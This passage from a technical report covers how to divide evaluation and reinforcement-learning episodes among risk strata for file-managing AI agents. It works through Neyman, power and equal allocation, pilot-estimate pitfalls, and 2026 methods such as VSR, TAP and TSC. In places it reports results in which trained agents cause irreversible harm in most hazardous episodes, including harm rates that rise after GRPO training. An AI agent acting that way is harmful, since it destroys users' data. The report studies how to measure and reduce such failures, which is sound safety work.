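**Power allocation** sets nₕ proportional to Wₕ raised to a power between 0 and 1, as a compromise between equal allocation (a power of 0) and proportional allocation (a power of 1). With a power of ½, a stratum 100 times as large as another gets 10 times as many episodes. The method is useful when the tester wants a good overall estimate and a usable one for each small stratum.

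### An example with 1,000 episodes

Suppose an agent that manages files has the three strata below. All the numbers are invented.

| Stratum | Share of use | Failure rate | Spread | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 0.90 | 1% | 0.099 | 1 |
| Deletions with a backup | 0.09 | 10% | 0.300 | 10 |
| Deletions without a backup | 0.01 | 50% | 0.500 | 100 |

The overall failure rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.3%. If 1,000 episodes are used to estimate it, proportional allocation gives the groups 900, 90 and 10. Neyman allocation divides the episodes in proportion to each group's share times its spread (0.0895, 0.0270 and 0.0050), which gives about 737, 222 and 41. Deletions without a backup therefore get about four times as many episodes as under proportional allocation, but still only 4% of the budget.

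A developer may care more about expected harm than about the number of failures. If a failure counts as 1, 10 or 100 units of harm depending on its stratum, the expected harm per task is 0.009 + 0.090 + 0.500 = 0.599. Deletions without a backup are 1% of use but account for 83% of the expected harm. Multiplying each stratum's spread by its severity weight gives the spread of harm, so share times spread becomes 0.0895, 0.270 and 0.500. Neyman allocation now assigns about 104, 314 and 582 episodes to the three strata.

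The next table compares the rules on both targets. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which is roughly the typical size of an estimate's error.

| Rule | Routine | With backup | Without backup | Standard error, failure rate (true value 2.3%) | Standard error, expected harm (true value 0.599) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.44 points | 0.161 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.51 points | 0.032 |
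| Power of ½ | 703 | 222 | 74 | 0.39 points | 0.061 |
| Neyman, for failure rate | 737 | 222 | 41 | 0.38 points | 0.080 |
| Neyman, for expected harm | 104 | 314 | 582 | 0.89 points | 0.027 |

The choice of rule makes a moderate difference when estimating the failure rate. Proportional allocation gives a variance 32% above the minimum, and power allocation comes within 2% of the minimum, partly by luck, because failures in this example are also more common in the smaller strata. When estimating expected harm, proportional allocation gives about 35 times the variance of the best allocation, so a tester using it would need about 35,000 episodes to match the best allocation's precision.

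Neyman allocation gives the dangerous stratum most of the episodes only when the quantity being estimated includes severity. The stratum also got extra episodes for estimating the failure rate alone, but only because the agent's behaviour there was so unpredictable, with a 50% failure rate on deletions without a backup. If the agent failed on 1% of those deletions, Neyman allocation for the failure rate would give the stratum about 8 episodes, fewer than its proportional 10. With the severity weights, the stratum would still get about 217.

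Equal allocation gives a variance for expected harm only about a third above the minimum. The rarer strata have worse failures, so share times severity weight is almost the same in every stratum (0.9, 0.9 and 1.0). A developer who knows the shares and severity weights but not the failure rates could allocate episodes by share times weight. Here that gives 321, 321 and 357 episodes, with a variance about 29% above the minimum.

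The severity weights are a judgement, however, and the allocation depends heavily on them. If a failure without a backup counted as 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, that stratum would get 933 of the 1,000 episodes. A single allocation also can't estimate both expected harm and the failure rate well. The best allocation for expected harm leaves only 104 episodes for 90% of the agent's work, which more than doubles the standard error of the failure rate.

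Prices affect the allocation less. Suppose an episode without a backup costs four units because it needs a full simulated computer, the others cost one, and the tester has 1,000 units to spend. The best allocation for expected harm is then about 66, 199 and 184 episodes. The stratum without a backup, with 184, no longer has the most episodes, but it takes 74% of the money.

### Estimating the spreads from a pilot

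The example assumed that the tester already knew the failure rates, which are what the test is meant to measure. In practice, testers usually run a pilot first, with a few episodes from every stratum, to estimate each stratum's spread. They then put the estimates into Neyman's formula.

A small pilot can easily record no failures. If the agent fails on 1% of routine tasks, ten pilot episodes will contain no failure about 90% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, and the formula gives routine tasks no further episodes. The tester would estimate a failure rate of zero for routine tasks, which make up 90% of the agent's work, and miss 0.9 percentage points of the 2.3% overall failure rate.

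The same thing can happen to a rare and severe stratum. If the agent fails on 2% of its encounters with a hazard, a pilot of ten episodes will contain no failures 82% of the time, and a pilot of 30 will contain none 55% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a severity weight, even a weight of 100.

Economists have studied this problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group, which are similar to two strata of equal weight. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that whether the estimated version of Neyman allocation does worse than an equal split depends on the ratio of the two groups' true spreads. If outcomes follow a normal distribution and the pilot has 20 people in total, the equal split is better whenever that ratio is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the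 range narrows to 0.81 to 1.23.

The ranges are wider for outcomes with heavy tails, where a few extreme values account for much of the variation. For one skewed distribution, the equal split was better at any ratio from 0.49 to 2.22 with a pilot of 20, and from 0.64 to 1.61 with a pilot of 50. This is a problem for safety testing, because rare failures produce extremely heavy tails. Kurtosis, the measure of tail weight that Cai and Rafi use, is 3 for a normal distribution and about 98 for a yes-or-no outcome with a 1% failure rate.

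Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance of an equal split in a two-arm experiment, but Cai and Rafi prove that the loss from using estimated spreads has no upper limit. They also examined ten completed experiments from a public registry and found that the two arms often had similar spreads, so Neyman allocation would have gained little. The potential gain is greater in the file example, where the largest spread is five times the smallest, but the tester would have to estimate the spreads well enough to achieve it.

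Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated nine designs based on four well-known field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the average loss from estimated Neyman allocation was infinite in six of the nine, because an arm whose pilot outcomes were all identical got no one in the main experiment. The loss reached 72% in the stratified design. Balanced assignment, which ignores the pilot, never lost more than 5.59% in any of them. (Cai and Rafi avoid the infinite case by returning to an equal split whenever an estimated spread is zero.)

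Yamin proposes a more cautious rule that uses a confidence interval for each spread. For two arms, it puts the midpoints of the intervals into Neyman's formula. After a small pilot, both intervals are wide and their midpoints are close together, so the split stays nearly even. It moves towards Neyman allocation as the evidence improves. In the simulations, this rule never did worse than balanced assignment by more than 0.09 percentage points. With a pilot of 500, it achieved 47% of the possible gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for the ordinary estimated version of Neyman allocation.

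Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n, or about 100 out of 1,000. For 50,000 episodes, the pilot would be about 1,360. Divided equally among 50 strata, that is about 27 episodes each, and a hazard with a 2% failure rate would show no failures in 27 episodes 58% of the time. Yamin derived the guideline for two arms, so the pilot it gives may be too small for a design with many strata.

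### Tests on language models

Several research teams tried versions of Neyman allocation on language models and classifiers in 2026. Their results all concern how accurately a tester can estimate a finished model's performance from a limited number of checks. None of the teams used the resulting allocation to train a model.

Estimating the spreads with a cheaper model avoids the need for a pilot. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer every test question ten times, then sorted the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They estimated the spread of the larger model they wanted to test as √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average fraction of the small model's answers that agreed with its most common answer. The 0.75 keeps a stratum from losing nearly all its checks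 when the small model always gives the same answer.

The table shows the mean squared error of five allocation rules on one test of academic knowledge, as a percentage of the error from drawing questions at random. Mean squared error equals the variance when an estimate is right on average.

| Rule | 50 checks | 800 checks | Average over five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95.0% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
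| Proportional | 92.6% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Power of ½ | 89.3% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman | 85.7% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Neyman with true spreads | 84.3% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

Approximate Neyman allocation performed nearly as well as the version that uses each group's true spread, which a tester couldn't use in practice. Across four benchmarks, the approximate version needed 15% to 28% fewer checks than random sampling to reach the same precision.

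The smaller differences in the table are probably noise. At 100 checks, the approximate rule did better than the true spreads (80.7% against 85.7%), which should be impossible apart from chance and rounding. Liu and colleagues also tried adding 5 instead of 0.75. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, this makes the allocation almost identical to proportional allocation, but its average was 87.6%, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation. Because two nearly identical rules differed by almost 4 points, the table is weak evidence that the approximate rule is better than power allocation, which needs no second model.

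For the same reason, the method varies the number of checks less than its name suggests. With 0.75 added, the estimated spreads range only from 0.75 to 1.25, so a stratum can get at most 1.67 times as many checks as another of the same size. That is much less than the fivefold difference between the true spreads in the file example.

#### Learning the spreads along the way

TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, updates the allocation after every check. It starts with a few checks per stratum and keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's spread. At each step it draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the next check from the stratum where, given those values, it would reduce the variance most. A stratum with few checks has a wide distribution, so the value drawn is sometimes large and the stratum gets another check. This makes it hard for a stratum to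 drop out because its first few checks showed little spread by chance.

Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for online comments, with five strata based on the classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the comments in the least confident stratum and 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with the true spreads, so 1 is ideal. In the "two-stage" method, the tester runs one pilot and puts the estimated spreads directly into the formula. In the "greedy" method, the tester re-estimates the spreads after every check and relies entirely on the latest estimates.

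| Checks | Equal | Two-stage | Greedy | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 600 | 1.17 | 4.73 | 9.48 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

The two methods that treat their estimates as exact do worse, relative to the ideal method, as the budget grows, probably because a stratum with no errors in its pilot gets almost no further checks. Its contribution to the error then stays the same while the ideal method's error keeps falling. With 2,000 checks, the greedy method assigned 1,506 to the least confident stratum. An allocation based on the true spreads would have assigned it 703, and TS-Neyman assigned it 695.

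The failures were worse in a simulation with yes-or-no errors at rates from 2% to 35%. The greedy method's error reached 79 times the ideal and the two-stage method's reached 38 times, while equal allocation's stayed below 1.5 times. In a separate test with continuous outcomes, the greedy method was nearly ideal after only five pilot observations per stratum. Continuous measurements are almost never identical, so the estimated spread is rarely zero. Pilots might therefore be more useful if the grader scores how much damage an agent did, rather than only whether it failed. But if most episodes do no damage, most scores will still be zero.

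#### Correcting a two-step design

A two-step design can work if the tester doesn't assume that a stratum with no observed failures has a failure rate of zero. Choi and colleagues check ten answers per stratum and then add half a success and half a failure to each stratum's counts. With no failures in ten, the estimated failure rate becomes 0.5/11, or about 4.5%, and the estimated spread is 0.21 instead of zero.

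In the file example, suppose the pilots of ten episodes each produce zero, one and five failures. Without the correction, routine tasks get none of the remaining 970 episodes. With it, the final totals are about 824, 144 and 32, and the variance of the estimated failure rate is only about 5% above the minimum. The estimated spread for routine tasks is twice the true value, but that error is much less harmful than an estimate of zero.

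After such a pilot, the tester can't simply average all the results in a stratum, because the pilot's outcomes influenced how many more results the tester collected. Choi and colleagues count the pilot answers as they are and use the second round to estimate only the answers that the pilot left out.

Data from other strata can also help estimate the spread within one stratum. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, treat each task in a benchmark as its own stratum and run it several times. After a pilot, they use the variation in success rates across all the tasks to estimate the spread of each one. If many tasks have mixed results, a task with four successes out of four probably has some spread too.

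Shen and colleagues compared methods on 107 combinations of a model and a benchmark, expressing each method's variance as a percentage of the variance from running every task equally often. The pooled method reduced the variance to 87.2% with an average of 8 runs per task and to 66.4% with 64. Raw pilot estimates reduced it only to 94.3% and 91.5%, even with the best pilot size chosen in hindsight. These estimates were zero for tasks with only successes or only failures in the pilot, so those tasks typically got just one more run. A simple correction applied to each task separately, much like Choi and colleagues', reduced the variance to 89.6% and 67.0%. Most of the improvement over the raw estimates therefore came from avoiding zeros, and pooling added a little more.

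All these methods were far from the 39% to 41% that would be possible with the true spreads. The pooled method also did up to 2.4% worse than equal runs on one benchmark, where the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed 96 of the 100 tasks. Safety strata may often look like this, since an agent with some training will handle most hazards correctly almost every time. Pooling is also risky when most strata are safe, because a severe stratum with no failures in its pilot will look safe too, and the tester may be slow to find out that it isn't.

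Pilots also add time, because the main allocation can't be final until every pilot run has finished, and some runs are slow. When Shen and colleagues waited for all the pilot runs, testing took 34% longer than with an equal split at 8 runs per task, and 11% longer at 64. Starting likely main runs before the pilots finished reduced the extra time to 11% and 7%.

These results suggest that a safety developer should rely more on shares and severity weights than on pilot estimates. In the file example, most of the 35-fold improvement comes from the severity weights, which the developer sets in advance. Allocating by share times weight gives a 27-fold improvement without a pilot, so knowing the exact spreads adds comparatively little.

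### Minimum quotas

Developers usually set a minimum quota to avoid giving any group too few episodes. They first give every group a fixed number of episodes and then divide the rest by a formula. Morikawa and colleagues recommend these quotas because a method that optimises a single average can neglect groups with a small share or a low spread, even when those groups matter for safety. They also advise testers to report how many checks each group received and to decide beforehand which groups need their own results.

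A quota can make the estimate for a sparsely sampled stratum more precise with little loss of precision in the overall failure rate. In the file example, Neyman allocation for the failure rate gives 41 episodes to deletions without a backup. If the tester sets a minimum of 100 per stratum, the allocation becomes about 692, 208 and 100. The variance of the estimated overall failure rate rises by 4%, while the variance of estimated expected harm falls by more than half. The standard error of the failure rate for deletions without a backup falls from 7.8 to 5 percentage points.

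Each stratum's quota has to be large enough that failures are likely to show up. The formulas in Choi et al. and Shen et al. require at least one check per stratum, which keeps the estimate valid but reveals almost nothing about a rare failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 29 independent episodes if the failure rate is 10%, 149 if it is 2%, and 299 if it is 1%. A developer could set higher quotas for more severe strata, where even a low failure rate is unacceptable.

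Quotas require more episodes when rollouts are grouped, because eight attempts at the same scenario aren't eight independent observations. If the agent always did the same thing in a given scenario, 41 episodes would provide only about as much information as five independent ones. Cai and Rafi make a similar point about pilot studies in which people belong to clusters, such as villages, and behave like others in their cluster. It is therefore safer to define the quota as a number of distinct scenarios. A quota of 149 scenarios, at eight rollouts each, takes 1,192 episodes.

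This quota limits how many strata a developer can have. A run of 50,000 episodes could meet it for at most 41 strata, leaving almost no episodes to divide by any other rule. The 2,400 merged cells described earlier would need almost 2.9 million episodes. A developer with 50,000 episodes would have to merge most of those cells, accept a much lower quota, or reserve the full quota for the few strata where a failure would do the most harm.

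## What the allocation rules do inside reinforcement learning

A tester uses these rules to estimate a failure rate more precisely. A developer training an agent needs a precise gradient instead, because a noisy one pushes each update partly in a random direction. The developer should therefore run more episodes in a stratum if doing so makes the gradient more precise.

The spreads also change during training. An agent that deletes the wrong files in half of its attempts at the start may do so in 1% of them a few hundred updates later, so an allocation based on early rollouts goes out of date.

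### Neyman allocation for gradients

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out which situations an agent should practise to get the least noisy gradient from a fixed number of rollouts. They treat every moment of a rollout as a separate state, which consists of the instruction and everything the agent has done and seen so far. The visitation d(s) is how often the current agent reaches state s in ordinary practice, and μ(s) is the rate at which the developer samples it. If the developer corrects the updates for the difference between the two rates, the variance of the gradient is

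Σ d(s)² × M(s) / μ(s) − a constant

M(s) is the average of (reward − baseline)² × (size of the gradient)² over the actions the agent might take, where the baseline is a reference reward for that state. This has the same form as the survey formula, with visitation in place of the stratum share and M(s) in place of the squared spread. The same Lagrange argument gives the best sampling rate:

μ(s) proportional to d(s) × √M(s)

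Two conditions simplify this. One is that, within a state, the expected squared size of the gradient doesn't depend on the reward. M(s) then equals σ(s)² × G(s), where σ(s) is the standard deviation of the reward from that state and G(s) is the average squared size of the gradient there. The other condition is that G(s) is the same in every state. If both hold,

μ(s) proportional to d(s) × σ(s)

This is Neyman allocation, with each state's visitation as its share and the standard deviation of its reward, σ(s), as its spread. Compared with natural sampling, it lowers the variance by an amount equal to G times the variance of σ(s) across states, so there is no reduction if all states have the same spread.

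Real agents won't meet these conditions exactly, but Wang and colleagues also prove that the simple rule still beats natural sampling if the standard deviation of M(s)/σ(s)², as a fraction of its mean, is less than two-thirds of the standard deviation of σ(s). With pass-or-fail rewards, that limit is never above about 17%, and with the shares and failure rates of the file example it is under 5%. The simple rule may still help when gradient sizes vary more than that, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

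Rare failures probably violate the condition on the reward, because a model's gradient is larger for an unlikely action than for a likely one. Suppose a single choice between a safe and a destructive action decides the outcome. If the agent picks the destructive action 1% of the time, the squared gradient for that action is about 9,800 times as large as for the safe one. The simple rule would sample a state with a 50% failure rate five times as often as an equally common state with a 1% failure rate. Under the full formula, that ratio is about 2.6 if the baseline is the average reward and about 25 if it is the best possible baseline. The discrepancy should be smaller in a long rollout, where many other actions contribute to the gradient, but the simple rule's exact numbers are still unreliable when failures are rare.

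Without a correction, the sampling rates change the objective that the agent learns to maximise. The correction multiplies each update by an importance weight, which is the stratum's share in deployment divided by its sampling rate. Suppose an agent can't see whether a hazard is present, checking reduces its reward by 0.05, and skipping the check reduces it by 0.4 if the hazard is there. If 10% of episodes contain the hazard, skipping loses 0.04 on average and the agent learns not to check. If the developer raises the rate to 40% without a correction, skipping loses 0.16 and the agent learns to check. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these rates in some experiments, with the hazard in 40% of training episodes and the rollouts reweighted to match an expected 10% in deployment. The correction suits a developer who wants the best average result under natural conditions. A developer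 who oversamples a stratum because its failures are severe may prefer the changed objective, and can leave the weights out or multiply the shares by severity before computing them.

### Restarting from uncertain moments

Nobody can compute d(s) or σ(s) exactly for a large language model, so Wang and colleagues' practical method, VSR, approximates both. It keeps a store of states from recent rollouts and restarts the agent from those where the outcome seems most uncertain. Each update has four steps:

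1. VSR fills part of the batch with saved states (half for maths, 30% for agent tasks) and the rest with fresh tasks. It picks saved states in proportion to their estimated spread.
2. The agent makes eight attempts from each starting point.
3. GRPO, or a similar method, computes the update from the new steps only.
4. VSR saves the intermediate states of successful fresh rollouts and deletes states that are more than a few updates old.

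For a state that lies a fraction α of the way through a successful rollout, VSR estimates the chance of success as

p = (1 − α) × p₀ + α

where p₀ is the agent's success rate from the start of the task. The estimated spread is √(p(1 − p)). If the agent solves a task once in eight attempts, this comes to 0.33 at the start, 0.50 halfway through and 0.28 nine-tenths of the way through, so VSR favours the middle.

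The table gives average scores on six maths tests and success rates on two agent tasks, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms). The ordinary method is GRPO for maths and its variant GiGPO for the agent tasks. Most figures come from a single training run.

| Task and model size | Before training | Ordinary method | With VSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion parameters | 37.2% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
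| Maths, 3 billion | 15.7% | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Sokoban, 1.5 billion | 9.4% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 17.2% | 21.5% | 25.9% |
| BabyAI, 1.5 billion | 14.1% | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| BabyAI, 3 billion | 14.9% | 42.9% | 49.1% |

The variance rule accounts for only a small part of these gains. On BabyAI, the smaller model reached 46.1% when VSR picked saved states at random, so most of the improvement came from restarting partway through. Over three runs of each version, the variance rule averaged 48.2% and random picking 44.0%, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.3 points. On maths, the first saved states came from a stronger model's solutions. Restarting the 3-billion-parameter model from random points in those solutions raised its score from 15.4% to 17.1%, nearly half of the total gain.

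Keeping the saved states up to date mattered more. When Wang and colleagues stopped replacing them, the smaller model's BabyAI score fell to 36.7%. The model learned faster at first and then stalled, as one would expect if the spreads had changed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical VSR is biased. It changes where rollouts start without applying importance weights, so the agent no longer optimises its average result on the original tasks. It also saves states only from successful rollouts, which suits their experiments because success was rare.

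In a safety stratum, failure is usually the rare outcome. If an agent handles a hazard in seven of eight attempts, VSR's estimated spread falls steadily from 0.33 at the start of the rollout to zero at the end. The method would mostly restart the agent near the beginning, and never from the point where a failed rollout went wrong. A developer could also save states from failures, such as the moment after the agent writes a delete command with the wrong path but before it runs the command. In a test by Wang and colleagues, 36% of groups that started late in a failed rollout had mixed results, so these states can still be informative.

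### When failures are too rare to produce an update

A rollout group changes the agent only if its rewards differ. If the agent fails with probability p, all the rewards in a group of eight are the same with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the formula for any group size. The table applies it to a stratum with 5,000 episodes, or 625 groups, and assumes that every scenario has the same failure rate.

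| Failure rate | Spread | Chance of a mixed group | Expected mixed groups out of 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 99% | 620 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 57% | 356 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 15% | 93 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 7.7% | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.8% | 5 |

A failure rate of 99% gives the same numbers as a rate of 1%, because the group is mixed whenever at least one rollout differs from the rest.

Neyman allocation gives a stratum with a 50% failure rate 16 times as many episodes as an equally common stratum with a 0.1% failure rate. The rule therefore moves episodes away from a hazard as the agent gets better at avoiding it. This is efficient for the gradient, because most of the episodes moved would have changed nothing. But a failure rate of 0.1% may still be far too high if each failure destroys someone's data.

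A rare failure produces a strong update when it appears. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out that a lone success among n rollouts gets a standardised advantage of √(n − 1). By the same formula, a lone failure among eight rollouts gets about −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure in an evenly split group. The agent's progress then depends on whether that one rollout is sampled.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a 1% failure rate, a group of 32 is mixed 27.5% of the time, but it uses as many rollouts as four groups of eight, which would contain 0.31 mixed groups on average. Larger groups help even less if the failures come from a few scenarios. If 2% of a stratum's scenarios have a 50% failure rate and the rest are safe, the average is still 1%, but only about 2% of groups of eight are mixed. Koyluoglu found a similar pattern in maths training, where the share of groups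 with equal rewards fell only from 62% to 31% as the group size rose from 4 to 32. Most of these groups came from problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

#### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

Increasing the penalty for severe failures to compensate for their rarity has no effect in GRPO when a group has only two reward values. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so a single failure among eight attempts gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000.

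Dong and colleagues tested larger penalties while training agents on harmless requests that occasionally lead to irreversible damage. The agent can't tell from the request whether a hazard is present, and checking first slightly reduces its reward. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model caused harm in 91.6% of the episodes that contained a hazard. After GRPO, the figure was 99.7%, and with penalties eight times as large it was still 94.3%. Each rollout in a group draws its own hidden state, so a careless rollout usually encounters no hazard and scores slightly higher than a careful one.

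The paper's own method, TAP, standardises the rewards in a group and then gives the worst rollouts exponentially more weight. A single failure among eight rollouts then gets an advantage of about −6.9 instead of −2.65, while the values in an evenly split group hardly change. The harm rate fell to 66.5%, and the agent still completed 99.0% of the tasks without a hazard. On another benchmark, which used the 40% and 10% hazard rates, the harm rate was 31.2% before training, 86.3% after GRPO and zero after TAP. The gains were smaller for some other models. TAP also needs at least one failure in the group.

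Some methods designed to preserve rare successes could make rare failures harder to correct. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) scales down the updates from groups in which most rollouts succeed, so that a model doesn't forget unusual correct solutions. On maths, this raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. But if an agent fails in 1% of rollouts, about 97% of the groups of eight that contain both successes and failures have only one failure, so the method would weaken the updates that teach the agent to avoid it.

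#### Hazards the agent always gets wrong

A variance-based rule also takes episodes away from a hazard that the agent always gets wrong, because the rewards there don't vary either. The average reward distinguishes this case from a hazard the agent always handles, so a developer should track that average for each stratum.

More episodes won't help if the agent has no chance of succeeding, since every episode in a group will get the same reward. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a remedy for models that reason before answering, in which the model learns from an explicit safe example when every answer in a group is unsafe. For an agent that takes actions, the developer could supply a demonstration, or restart the agent partway through a safe rollout, as VSR does.

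### Keeping every stratum in the mix

Wang and colleagues suggest a smoothed mixture for cases where every state must keep some chance of selection:

μ = (1 − ε) × (variance-based rate) + ε × (natural rate)

With ε = 0.2, a fifth of the samples follow natural visitation and the rest follow the variance rule. Every state is sampled at no less than a fifth of its natural rate, so no importance weight can exceed 1/ε, or 5.

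A fifth of a rare hazard's natural rate gives it almost no episodes. Suppose the agent in the file example has learned to handle deletions without a backup and now fails on 0.1% of them, while the other failure rates are still 1% and 10%. The table shows three ways to divide 50,000 episodes. In the last column, the smoothing part gives each stratum an equal share instead of its natural share.

| Stratum | Variance rule only | 20% natural | 20% equal |
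|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 38,313 | 39,650 | 33,984 |
| Deletions with a backup | 11,552 | 10,142 | 12,575 |
| Deletions without a backup | 135 | 208 | 3,441 |

Natural smoothing adds only 73 episodes to the severe stratum, while equal smoothing adds about 3,300. The developer could also split the smoothing part according to severity, or set a minimum quota for the same purpose. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even 3,441 episodes would contain only about three mixed groups, so the stratum's current contribution to the gradient isn't the main reason to keep it.

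The main reason is that the failure rate can rise again as the agent learns other things. If it returned to 10%, about 10 of the roughly 17 groups under the variance rule would be mixed over the whole run. Equal smoothing would produce about 245 mixed groups out of 430, enough for the developer to notice the change early and for the agent to relearn. If an early estimate had put the spread at zero, the variance rule would have allocated no groups at all.

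Some evidence from other tasks suggests that such reversals happen. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, trained a model on maths problems for three passes. Of the problems it solved in every attempt during the second pass, 81.2% stayed fully solved in the third. Some of the other 18.8% may have had only one wrong answer, which matters little in maths but could be serious in a scenario with a severe hazard. Koyluoglu also cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of queries went from equal to mixed rewards during training.

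Koyluoglu's own method, TSC, uses random draws to return to neglected groups, much like TS-Neyman. Its strata are nine bins of maths problems, sorted by how often the untrained model solves them. For each selection, TSC draws a random estimate of every bin's reward spread and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. A bin's distribution widens while TSC isn't using it, so the method never formally removes a bin. In one 250-step experiment, though, problems that the untrained model never solved made up 34% of the pool but about 0% of what TSC selected. A severe stratum therefore needs a fixed minimum allocation, because uncertainty may grow too slowly to bring it back.

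### Methods that move rollouts between tasks

Several other methods use reward variance to decide which tasks get rollouts. Experiments with these methods covered maths, code and search, but not safety strata.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adjust the number of rollouts for each task in a batch. For RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others, they show that a task with n rollouts contributes a gradient variance proportional to

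p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

This assumes that the reward and the size of the gradient are uncorrelated. The total is lowest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), with n limited to at least three rollouts and at most a set maximum. If two scenarios with failure rates of 50% and 1% share 16 rollouts, the formula gives about 13 to the first and 3 to the second. The second scenario then produces a mixed group 3.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% if each scenario had eight rollouts.

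Stratum shares don't appear in this formula because the batch already reflects them. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes them, and approximates the noise in an update as the sum over all bins of share × variance / rollouts per task. If the average number of rollouts per task is fixed, this noise is lowest when each bin's rollouts per task are proportional to its standard deviation. The bin's total number of rollouts is then proportional to its share times its standard deviation, as in Neyman allocation.

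Nguyen and colleagues' VIP method predicts each task's current success rate from recent results on tasks with similar wording. This keeps the predictions up to date as the agent changes, and adds about 1% to training time. Wording may not be enough for safety scenarios, since the same instruction can be harmless on one disk and dangerous on another.

Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, runs a few pilot rollouts on each of many tasks, then runs more only on tasks with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. If every pilot rollout succeeds, it removes the task permanently. With 16 pilot rollouts, a scenario that the agent fails 10% of the time would get no further rollouts in 93% of cases. A scenario that it fails 1% of the time would have an 85% chance of being permanently removed after its first pilot.

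Developers could exempt severe strata from these cut-offs with a modest amount of extra compute. Kim and colleagues found that final accuracy was similar with and without the upper limit. Turning off permanent removal left accuracy almost unchanged (46.9% against 46.8%) but raised the number of rollouts per update by 30%.

Another problem is that training tasks often differ from the tasks that matter after release. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with L2RR, a method that measures whether the update from each training task would also improve results on a small held-out set of target tasks. L2RR samples the helpful tasks more often and penalizes tasks that have recently produced only equal rewards. In one comparison, the average score was 50.9% with the full method and 48.9% with uniform sampling rates.

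This may be the most natural of these methods to adapt to safety, because the target set could consist of severe hazards. The developer would then directly specify what matters, and the sampler would favor training tasks that improve performance on it. But the feedback would be weak if the agent rarely failed on the target set, and the penalty for equal rewards would still reduce the sampling of hazards that the agent usually handles.

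The table lists the main gains. DAPO, the comparison in one row, generates extra rollouts to replace the groups it discards.

| Method | What it adjusts | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | Rollouts per task | Correct answers on a search test rose from 20.0% to 23.2% with one training method and from 10.4% to 17.6% with another |
| Pilot-Commit | Which tasks get a full set of rollouts | Same maths accuracy as GRPO with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts for large groups, and 1.0 to 1.4 times fewer for groups of 16 |
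| L2RR | Sampling rate of each task | 1.2 to 2.6 points more than DAPO on maths, with 1.5 to 3.5 times fewer rollouts |
| TSC | Sampling rate of each difficulty bin | Best maths accuracy of 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for uniform sampling |

VIP lowered some maths scores despite its gains elsewhere. On one test, the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%. That test has only 30 problems, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

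Reducing the number of wasted groups doesn't necessarily make a better agent, either. Koyluoglu compared TSC with uniform sampling for ten combinations of batch size and group size. TSC removed 55% to 96% of the equal-reward groups, but its effect on accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +2.1 points and didn't correlate with the share removed. The gain did correlate with the range of difficulty in each update (0.88), although deliberately widening that range helped much less than the correlation suggested. The best learning rate also differed between the two samplers in four of the ten combinations, so a developer who changes the mix of strata should retune the learning rate before judging the new mix.

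## What published training mixes show

Several teams that train agents for safety have published their data mixes, and a few retrained an agent on a different mix. Kang and colleagues made the clearest comparison: they trained the 9-billion-parameter base model of their desktop agent, SCOPE, on five mixes.

### SCOPE's paired tasks

Most of SCOPE's safety data comes from pairs of tasks. Each pair starts with an ordinary task, such as entering a formula in a timesheet, showing the result to two decimal places and saving the file. A program scores the finished work. To check the program, Kang and colleagues run it on the untouched file, on a correct file and on near misses, such as a file with the right formula but the wrong number format. They accept the task only if the untouched file scores about 0, the correct file scores 1 and every near miss scores less than 1.

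They then make a hazardous version with the same goal and the same scoring program. It contains one hazard from five families:

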